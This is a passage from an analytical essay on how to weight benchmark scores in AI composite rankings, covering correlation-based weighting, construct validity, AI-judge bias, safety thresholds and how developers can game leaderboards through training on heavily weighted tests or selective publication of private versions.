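|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (knowledge quiz) | 25% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| M (mathematics) | 25% | 61% | 25% | 61% |
| G (coding agent task) | 25% | 61% | 25% | 63% |
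| S (safety test) | 25% | −26% | 49% | −24% |

The negative figure for S means that models with higher composite scores tend to be less safe. Improving safety still raises the composite, since a model that gains 10 points on S gains 2.5 points overall under equal weights. CRITIC nearly doubles the nominal weight of S, but the effective weight hardly changes. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, the effective weight of S stays negative until its nominal weight passes 45%.

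Because a negative share of the variation makes little sense, Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, the main effect. This is the average fraction by which the composite's variance would fall if one variable were held fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, it equals the squared correlation between the variable and the composite. Under equal weights, it is 0.93 for each of K, M and G and 0.38 for S. But the main effect isn't a pure measure of importance either. K scores as high as M only because the two rise in step, and deleting K would barely change the composite. Squaring also hides that S is negatively correlated with the composite.

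The mismatch is common in published rankings. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% and a main effect of about 0.20. Recruiters' opinions had a nominal weight of 10% and a main effect of 0.54. Paruolo and colleagues also show that putting every variable on the same scale doesn't solve the problem. Their example is a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications.

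A designer could try to derive the nominal weights from the desired effective weights. In the invented suite, effective weights of 25% each require nominal weights of about 71% for K, 5% each for M and G, and 19% for S. A point on the quiz would then count as much as about 15 points on mathematics, a much worse trade-off than before. Paruolo and colleagues, who measured importance by the main effect, found that because of correlations in the data, often no set of positive weights could achieve the stated importance.

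### What the score matrix leaves out

The central objection to diagnostic weights is that they are based on how precise a benchmark is and how much it repeats other benchmarks, rather than on how important it is. Importance depends on the assessment's purpose, and the score matrix contains no information about that.

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions, a research group wants one to help prove theorems, and both have the same invented matrix. A formula that uses only the matrix has to give them the same weights, although the bank presumably cares more about safety and the research group more about mathematics. Any such formula therefore gives at least one of them the wrong weights.

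If the row called S contained marks for writing limericks, with the same four numbers, CRITIC would still give it a weight of 49% and peer agreement would still give it a weight of zero. Neither weight depends on whether the row measures safety or limericks, which anyone choosing the weight would surely want to know first.

The OECD handbook similarly calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. It also warns that weighting by statistical quality can favour whatever is easy to measure, and that a high correlation doesn't by itself prove double counting. In an index of how ready countries were for e-business, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. Whether to count these as one thing or two depends on what the index is meant to capture, so the handbook recommends examining the indicators as well as their correlation.

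### When precision is enough

The best reply is that importance doesn't always come into it. If every benchmark measures the same property, the benchmarks are like several thermometers in one room, and nobody asks which thermometer matters most. Each score is then the property plus an error:

score on b = property + error on b

Inverse-variance weighting is correct if the errors are independent and all the scores are on the same scale. Epoch's index uses a more flexible version of the same idea.

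The first condition is that one property causes all the scores. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* calls this a reflective model, because the indicators reflect the property that causes them. In a formative model, the indicators make up the thing being measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. The signs need not correlate, and leaving one out would change what the total means. Weighting them by precision would give the most influence to whichever sign was easiest to record.

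One can tell the two apart by asking whether the user would accept a substitute. Someone tracking general progress might replace the coding task G with a more precise mathematics test, but someone choosing a coding assistant would not. The same suite can therefore be reflective for one purpose and formative for another, and *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) leaves the choice between the two to researchers and subject experts. So a fully automated weighting scheme still needs an expert to decide whether it applies.

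The second condition, that the errors are independent, is easier to overlook. Averaging removes errors only if they differ from test to test. If all the tests in a suite favour the same style of answer, adding more such tests makes the composite look more precise without making it more accurate.

### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Psychologists use two kinds of correlation to check whether a test measures the property it is named for. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to correlate with each other, and discriminant validity requires them to correlate less with tests of other properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why AI evaluation needs both. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, the scores provide no evidence for a separate mathematical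 ability.

Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models from 31 families on at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its authors claimed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. After excluding four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

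Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but they often agreed just as well with capability benchmarks with different labels. Among safety tests, correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative for refusal, safety detection and bias. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

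In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability tests with the same label and 0.032 for pairs of safety tests with the same label. The gain was 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning test and one knowledge test, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests. These results therefore give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

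The most awkward finding for peer agreement is that the way two benchmarks were marked predicted their correlation better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

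This doesn't prove that the judges cause the similarity, because every judged test also required free text, and the models' writing could be part of the explanation. Format and concept probably overlap too, because a group of the refusal tests used judges. But the bias tests showed a similar pattern without relying on that comparison. Results for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than results for gender across two benchmarks. The main findings also held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

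For peer-agreement weights, this is a serious problem. Take four benchmarks that all measure one property, whose variance across models is 1. Three use AI judges, and each has an error shared with the other two judged tests (variance 1) plus an independent error (variance 1). The fourth uses exact matching and has only an independent error, with a variance of 2. All four are equally accurate on their own, but the weights affect the accuracy of the composite:

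| Rule | Weight of each judged test | Weight of the fourth test | Error variance of the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Peer agreement, by correlation | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Inverse variance, from repeated runs | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.02 |

The fourth test should get twice the weight of the others because it is the only one without the judges' shared error. Weighting by peer agreement gives it less weight than the others because it lacks that error. Weighting by consistency across repeated runs does even worse, since a bias that recurs in every run doesn't show up as noise.

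*Benchmark²* calculates agreement only among benchmarks with the same label, which doesn't help if those benchmarks also share a format. Calculating agreement across the whole suite can raise a test's weight for measuring the wrong thing. BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. In a suite made up mostly of capability tests, peer agreement would give BBQ-accuracy a high weight because it tracks reasoning. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

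Refusal tests show how statistical agreement can conflict with a suite's purpose. Some check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. When higher scores mean better performance on both, the two correlate strongly and negatively. An assessor needs both, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on the first. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combined three such benchmarks and found an average correlation of −0.18, and reversing one score raised it. The reversal makes sense for estimating how readily a model refuses, but it would make a perverse safety grade, because the composite would reward either refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones.

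### Consistent judges can still be wrong

An AI judge can give the same verdict twice and still be biased, so checking for consistency won't exclude every bad judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of answers with known labels, collecting about 541,000 judgments. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong preference for one position. When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, each position should win half the time, but for Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of the time.

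High consistency is weaker evidence of validity than it seems here, because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly consistent. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts deals with position bias, but not with a judge's preference for a certain style of answer. Bias toward longer answers looks like a smaller problem than it used to, since the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

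Percent agreement with human labels can also overstate how well a model matches them. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

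A judge's performance on one kind of task is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. Using one reliability figure for every benchmark the judge scores would make some of the weights badly wrong.

### Predicting what the weights have not seen

A composite score built from the weights should predict results that weren't used to choose them. The easiest check is to leave out one benchmark, compute the weights from the rest, and see whether the composite predicts the missing scores. The check should also use models that weren't used to set the weights. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) has a good design for this. It splits models into two halves by owner and uses one half to find questions that don't favour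 a particular model family and to set the weights. It then applies those weights unchanged to the other half, with random selections of questions as a baseline. Splitting by owner prevents near-copies of one model from appearing in both halves.

Krumdick and colleagues' results showed that statistical models of capability predict unseen scores fairly well. But such predictions test the whole statistical model and don't show that its implied weights are better than equal ones. In the invented suite, any positive weights on M and G put the AI models in the same order as K, so holding out K can't show which weights are better. When S is held out, every positive combination of the other three benchmarks ranks the models in nearly the reverse of S's order. Predicting held-out benchmarks mainly tests how well a composite captures what the benchmarks share.

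Checking the weights against outcomes outside the suite is a much stronger test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this criterion validity, which includes whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. For a coding composite, the outcome might be the share of a company's programming tasks that each model completes without correction. The comparison should use models released at about the same time, because otherwise general progress would make nearly any composite seem to predict success.

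Comparing an index with an outside measure can be a weak check. The OECD handbook plots an index of countries' technological achievement against income per person and finds the expected link, but almost any index of national development would show one. Structural and predictive checks can also conflict, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports for economic benchmarks of frontier models.

UniScore made the most use of an outside outcome, but its results were mixed when compared with regression, and it weighted features of texts rather than benchmarks. The evidence for the Benchmark Health Index is mostly its stability and its separation of old tests from new ones. The evidence for Epoch's index is mostly how well its curves fit benchmark scores. Neither kind of evidence shows that the weights suit a particular deployment.

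### Stability when models drop out

Good weights shouldn't depend on whether any one model is in the comparison. In the invented suite, removing any one of the four models leaves S, which measures safety, with between 47% and 51% of the weight under CRITIC on raw scores. Under peer agreement with negative values set to zero, S gets zero weight in all four cases. Both rules easily pass this stability test despite giving safety such different weights, so passing it isn't enough to show that the weights are valid.

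A stability test can rule out a bad weighting method, but it can't show which of two stable methods is better. On real data, CRITIC didn't clearly pass even this test when Zhu and colleagues removed models at random.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Any formula also ought to do better than giving every benchmark the same weight. Psychologists learned how difficult this is decades ago. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of weighting test scores and other measures to predict real outcomes. The random weights in his comparison were always positive, and their figures are averages over 10,000 draws. The figures are correlations with the outcome:

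| Outcome | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients' diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The regression weights were fitted to the outcome, but equal weights still did better in two of the three comparisons. With few cases, regression partly fits chance patterns that don't recur. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable before it reliably beats equal weights. For the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's index, that would mean roughly 600 to 800 models with a known outcome, and nobody has a data set that large on deployment outcomes.

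The other reason is that quite different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Take two benchmarks with the same spread and a correlation r. One composite counts the second benchmark double, and another counts the first double. The correlation between the two composites is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If r is 0, the correlation between the two composites is 0.80. If r is 0.73, the average that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks, it is 0.97, so the choice of weights hardly matters. But if r is −0.80, as it is between M and S, it is zero. Dawes's result depends on the variables not correlating negatively with one another, so it is little reassurance for a suite that combines capability with safety.

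Equal weighting also depends on people having chosen sensible variables, put them on a common scale and worked out whether higher or lower scores are better. It avoids estimation errors in the weights, but it can't correct a badly chosen suite. *BenchScope* (2026) demonstrates this on six benchmarks and 4,576 models. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96, so equal weighting counted nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left most of the ranking intact (Kendall's tau of 0.946) but moved the leader to fourth place.

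*BenchScope* also drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal, in 19% when they varied somewhat more, and in 63% when they were very uneven. In the invented suite, if every possible set of weights is equally likely, D leads in 64% of cases, C in 32% and A in 5%. Publishing figures like these alongside a composite would let readers see how much the winner depends on the weights.

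Changing the weights sometimes has little effect on the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents at running an online shop, recomputed its scores with three weightings of its components, and the top four models and the last one kept their places. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how prompts change a model's tone, found the same four models at the top under every rule it tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Both results concern parts of a single benchmark, which are more likely to rank models similarly than the parts of a broad suite are.

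A compromise between fitted and equal weights is also possible. A post on a statistics blog that shares Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests a Bayesian model that keeps each weight within a modest factor of a common value unless the data strongly favour a larger difference. Its author had not tried the idea. It seems worth testing on benchmarks, though fitting the model would still require an outside outcome.

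### Safety tests and minimum scores

Letting a high score on one test offset a low score on another may be reasonable for mathematics and coding. It is much harder to defend when a model that readily helps with dangerous requests can offset that by answering more quiz questions correctly.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the ordinary average and the minimum when three of four components are 0.9. If the fourth is 0.1, the average is still 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.10. If the fourth falls to 0.01, the average is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.29. The paper favors the geometric mean because, with the minimum, one badly calibrated component can determine the whole score.

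But the geometric mean penalises only scores that are close to zero. On the invented matrix, it doesn't even change the leader:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
| Geometric mean | 0.456 | 0.560 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Lowest of the four scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average, with at least 0.60 required on S | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.693 | Fails |

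Ranking models by their lowest score puts C first, but it treats weak coding as if it were as serious as weak safety. Model A comes last because it is bad at coding, even though it has the best safety score. Setting a minimum score on the safety test alone is more precise. Model D fails it and is excluded, and the other three keep their ordinary averages.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial settings, uses hard checks of this kind. A convincing explanation can't make up for a failed safety check. The framework also reports which checks a system failed, because two systems with the same total can fail in very different ways. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, likewise recommend reporting capability, robustness and governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

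Setting a threshold still requires a value judgement, and the threshold can matter more than any weight. With a threshold of 0.50 on S, every invented model passes and D leads. At 0.60, C leads. At 0.75, only A passes, and it may be safe only because it is too weak to carry out harmful requests. Diagnostics can't determine which threshold is right, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable in the intended use.

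Chance also matters more, because a small error can turn a pass into a fail. If S has 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.60 will miss a 0.60 threshold about half the time. Requiring 95% confidence that the true score is at least 0.60 would raise the pass mark to about 0.68, which C would still reach. Few evaluators report the information needed to set such a pass mark. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

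The weak correlations between safety benchmarks are a good reason to set separate thresholds for several of them, since passing one is weak evidence of passing the others. But each added threshold is another chance to reject a safe model by mistake. If five independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of safe models, about 23% of safe models will fail at least one. Longer tests and a second run for borderline results would reduce that number without letting a high score in mathematics or coding offset a safety failure.

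## Raising scores where the weight lies

When a composite's weights are fixed, anyone can calculate how a higher score on any benchmark would change a model's rank. Under equal weights, the invented model B has a composite of 0.590 and the leader D has 0.708. B's four benchmark scores add up to 2.36 and D's to 2.83, so B needs another 0.47 to tie. It could gain at most 0.55 on the mathematics test M, 0.60 on the coding task G, 0.40 on the safety test S and 0.09 on the knowledge quiz K. Training B on the questions from either M or G alone could therefore move it from third place to first.

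### Training on a benchmark as bribery

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an election in which the models are the candidates and each benchmark is a voter that ranks them. Training a model on a benchmark's questions is like bribing that voter, because the model moves up in the voter's ranking while the other models stay in the same order. Voting researchers call this shift bribery. In this version, the developer pays a fixed cost for each benchmark however far the model moves, so the developer may as well push it to the top.

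The developer wants the cheapest set of benchmarks that puts its model first. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard when models are ranked by mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is hard because the model overtakes different rivals on each benchmark, so a set that closes the gap to one rival may do little to close the gap to another.

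This gives almost no practical protection. A suite of 24 benchmarks has about 17 million possible subsets, few enough for an ordinary computer to check, and Gordienko and colleagues solved their real cases exactly with standard optimisation software. Under the plain mean, the problem is easy if every benchmark costs the same, because the developer can pick the benchmarks with the largest attainable gains until the gains cover the deficit.

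A more useful measure from the same paper is instance-level robustness, the smallest number of benchmarks a developer must train on to reach the top of a given leaderboard. For the mean over m benchmarks,

robustness = smallest k for which the k largest attainable gains add up to at least m × (leader's mean − target's mean)

For B, the right-hand side is 0.47 and the largest gain is 0.60, so the robustness is 1.

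Gordienko and colleagues computed this number for two real test collections, taking each model in turn as the one to be promoted. They treated each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and each of the 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard as a separate benchmark. The table gives the median over all the models. Under pairwise majority, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the benchmarks.

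| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation deliberately favours the developer by assuming that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and never lowers its scores elsewhere, and that rivals do not respond. In practice, training on leaked questions may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks, so a real developer might well need to train on more tasks than the table shows.

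The perfect scores also affect the comparison between rules, because the mean depends on the size of a gain, while the mean win rate only counts the rivals overtaken. In the invented suite, B has to raise its scores on two benchmarks under the mean win rate, instead of one under the mean. But it could do so by going from 0.91 to 0.94 on K and from 0.40 to 0.66 on G, a total gain of 0.29, compared with 0.47 under the mean. A developer has to cheat on more benchmarks under the mean win rate, but that isn't always more work. If training on leaked questions usually brings a modest gain instead of a perfect score, the mean win rate's advantage over the mean could be much smaller. Gordienko and colleagues leave limits on the size of the gains to future work.

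A median over 4,507 models also mostly describes models with no chance of coming first. The share of models that could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer is a better figure for serious contenders. On BIG-Bench Hard, this share was 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. So the mean win rate still helps near the top, but pairwise majority may do at least as well.

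### Unequal weights

The formula for the mean assumes equal weights. Extending it to unequal fixed weights takes one more step, which is an addition here and not a result of Gordienko and colleagues. A gain on a benchmark raises the composite by the gain times the benchmark's weight, so the developer should sort the benchmarks by that product:

weighted robustness = smallest k for which the k largest values of weight × attainable gain add up to at least the leader's composite − the target's composite

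With equal weights, this is the original formula. If some benchmarks cost more to train on than others, dividing each benchmark's product by its cost is a good rule of thumb, though it doesn't always find the cheapest set.

The gain from gaming a benchmark depends on how far its score can be raised as well as on its weight. Weighting by inverse error variance gave K a weight of 0.48, but K comes last on the developer's list because B can raise its score there by only 0.09, which would add 0.04 to its composite. The other three benchmarks each have a weight of only about 0.17, yet B could add 0.10 to its composite through G, 0.09 through M and 0.07 through S.

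Concentrated weights make gaming easier if the heavily weighted benchmarks leave room for gains. Suppose a suite has 20 benchmarks, and a model that trails the leader by 0.06 on the composite could gain up to 0.30 on any of them. With equal weights, each benchmark can add at most 0.015 to the composite, so the developer has to train on four and raise their scores by a total of 1.20. If one benchmark has a quarter of the weight, a gain of 0.24 on that benchmark is enough. Training on fewer benchmarks also leaves less contamination to detect.

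CRITIC concentrates weight in this way, giving the safety test, S, a weight of 0.49 in the invented suite. Under those weights, D, the least safe model, trails C by 0.036. If the weights stay fixed, D could take the lead by gaining just over 7 points on the safety test, but would need more than 14 on mathematics or coding.

Concentrating weight on one test reduces the gain needed there to close a given gap, but weights that spread the models out also widen the gaps a developer has to close. Entropy weighting gives 0.54 of the weight to G, the test on which B has the most room to gain. It also raises B's deficit from 0.12 to 0.23, so the gain B needs on G falls only from 0.47 to 0.43. C could overtake D with a gain of 0.06 on any one test under equal weights, but would need 0.16 on G under entropy weights. Whether concentration makes gaming easier for a particular model therefore depends on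 how the new weights change the gap it has to close.

A developer can use published weights to see which evaluations would raise its overall score most per point gained. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, for example, one point on FrontierCode 2.0 adds as much as three points on AutomationBench-AA. A developer can make a similar estimate for Epoch AI's index from its formulas.

Hiding the weights of a simple weighted sum wouldn't help for long if the scores are public. Each model's scores and composite give one equation in the unknown weights, so four published composites are enough to solve for all four weights in the invented suite. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking the formula.

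### Publishing the best of several versions

A developer can also raise its score without training on a benchmark, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into Elo-style ratings.

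*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let some companies test versions privately and withhold the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

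To see how much luck was involved, they submitted one Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary chance, but a company that can withhold the lower score can publish only the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

The paper is less convincing on how much a company gains by testing many versions. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more versions should bring a larger gain.

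Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a clearer calculation. For K equally good versions,

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × standard deviation of the noise

The first factor is the average maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27, so the first few versions bring most of the gain. Messing applied the formula to 4,676 Arena comparisons, with 27 versions as in Meta's case, and then projected the result to the number of votes a new model typically has at launch:

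| Who judges the answers | Gain in the sample, in rating points | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges, five prompts each, averaged | 32 | 7 |

More votes average out the luck of which questions and voters a model gets, but a developer can still exploit the quirks of a single AI judge, however many answers the judge marks. The projected 10 points for human voting is far below either figure from Singh and colleagues, which suggests that luck is a fairly small problem for models with thousands of votes.

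In practice, versions differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is partly a sensible way to develop a model. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average version is real. The published score is still too high, but the company has released a better model than it would have by picking at random.

Luck can raise a composite score most through a benchmark that is both heavily weighted and short. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows this for an equal-weight average of MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the random error in the average.

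Suppose the invented task G has 50 items and the other three tests have 400 each. G then accounts for about 79% of the random variance in C's composite, which has a standard error of 0.020. Publishing the highest-scoring of five equally good versions of C would raise its composite by 0.023 on average if the versions' errors were independent. C trails D by 0.015, so this would usually put C first.

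Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 between the composite scores of models in one family. At that correlation, C's expected gain falls by about a quarter, to 0.017. In their examples, 27 related versions affect the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

They also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing only models from different providers. Even assuming no hidden versions were tested, only three leads were large enough to pass an ordinary significance test. Hidden selection hardly matters for the other 391, because their order was already uncertain. The top model on the leaderboard's first version did pass. If the correlation between that model's versions is at least 0.56, its lead would survive up to eight hidden versions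 but not 27, after a fuller correction for estimation error. Yang and Chen don't claim that its developer tested any hidden versions.

Banning private tests wouldn't remove the incentive. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a developer can gain by openly submitting copies of the same model, and they confirm it in simulations based on Arena data. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect because each copy receives its own votes and has another chance of coming first. A copy also changes the ratings of the models it competes against, but with enough votes that effect is small. The strategy works because a developer benefits from its best entry and loses nothing from the others. A copy needs little luck to move up the ranking, since the first-ranked model on the Arena beats the 20th only 58% of the time.

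### How developers respond to shared tests

Testing many versions on the Arena also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues increased their share of its prompts from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. They also found that raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. This is good evidence that developers could benefit from training for the Arena, though it doesn't establish how many do.

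In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examine what developers have done. They begin with a mathematical game in which developers divide their investment between capabilities to maximise a weighted win rate. If an evaluator gives one capability more weight, improving it becomes more valuable, other things being equal. Developers who are equally good at turning money into each capability can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise.

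They then analysed Arena ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved more where they were behind. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival, its next release improved by 4.8 points more. The gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model also shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But models didn't become interchangeable. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter.

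One would expect this pattern if developers were chasing the leaderboard, but it has other plausible explanations. A weak category may be easier to improve because rivals have already shown how, and customers want better coding whether or not anyone ranks it. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim, and their data don't cover changes in weights. Artificial Analysis changed the weights of its index several times in 2026, so one could check whether later models improved most on the tests that gained weight. The effect would be hard to isolate, though, because the changes came only months apart.

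The most detailed account so far of developers following benchmark weights is a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six invented AI companies, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. Each benchmark rewards a different mix of six capabilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. The companies never see the exact mix, so they start with a rough estimate, correct it when their scores differ from what they predicted, and invest accordingly. Language models make the companies' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

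Dave and colleagues set up the suite so that it rewards reasoning and coding more than consumers need. Simulated companies that follow the scores therefore neglect other things people want, especially communication early in a run and safety later. They don't have to cheat for this to happen, because their capabilities really improve.

They then replaced the public tests with private ones that rewarded a slightly different mix. The gap between scores and consumer satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three, including clinical reasoning. The public clinical reasoning test mostly rewarded knowledge. The private one gave more credit for general reasoning, where the companies were already strong because the rest of the suite rewarded it, so scores rose without any benefit to consumers.

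This is a warning about private tests that differ in content from the public ones they replace. It is much weaker evidence about how developers respond to secrecy, because in the rule-based runs at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same capabilities with different weights, and very little came from companies investing differently. The researchers set both the benchmark weights and the consumers' needs, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction about any real market.

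### Memorising, practising and improving

Suppose B's score on M rises from 0.45 to 0.93. Whatever caused the rise, B's composite under equal weights is now 0.710, which puts it first. B may have memorised the test questions. Its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions without using any from the test. Or B may have become better at mathematics in general.

Memorising is plainly gaming, but real improvement isn't, even if the developer chose mathematics only because of its weight. The composite's designer may have wanted to steer investment this way. Practice on similar questions is harder to classify. Gordienko and colleagues, following Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), call it "training on the test task" and keep it separate from leaked questions. If M is meant to measure mathematical ability in general, practice that helps only with its style of question inflates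 the score. But if a coding benchmark consists of the same repairs that customers need, practising them is real improvement. The ArenaHard result probably belongs in this middle group, since the training helped with one kind of prompt and did little elsewhere.

The robustness figures don't depend on whether a model's gains are honest either. They count the benchmarks on which it must improve. Under the mean win rate, a typical developer on BIG-Bench Hard would have to improve its model on 22 of the 24 tasks, even if every gain were real. A rule that is hard to rig therefore also puts a model with an exceptional but narrow talent at a disadvantage. That is reasonable for a measure of all-round ability, but less so for someone choosing a specialist.

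Telling the three explanations apart requires new tests. If B had memorised the questions, its score should fall back towards 0.45 on new questions of the same kind. If it had only practised that kind of question, it would do well on the new ones but show little progress on other mathematical work, such as finding the error in a proof. If it had really improved, it should do better on both. Writing such questions costs money, which is best spent on the benchmarks with the largest product of weight and attainable gain, because a developer has the most reason to raise its scores on those.

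## Changing the diagnostics to change the weights

Besides training a model on the most heavily weighted benchmarks, a developer can try to change the weights themselves when a formula computes them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024), a review of weighting methods, classes CRITIC and entropy weighting as "objective" because they derive the weights from the table of scores alone, without using anyone's preferences. Anyone who can change the table can therefore change the weights. In AI evaluation, the table comes from model developers, benchmark authors and the people who run the suite, and many of them care who ranks first.

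### A decoy model

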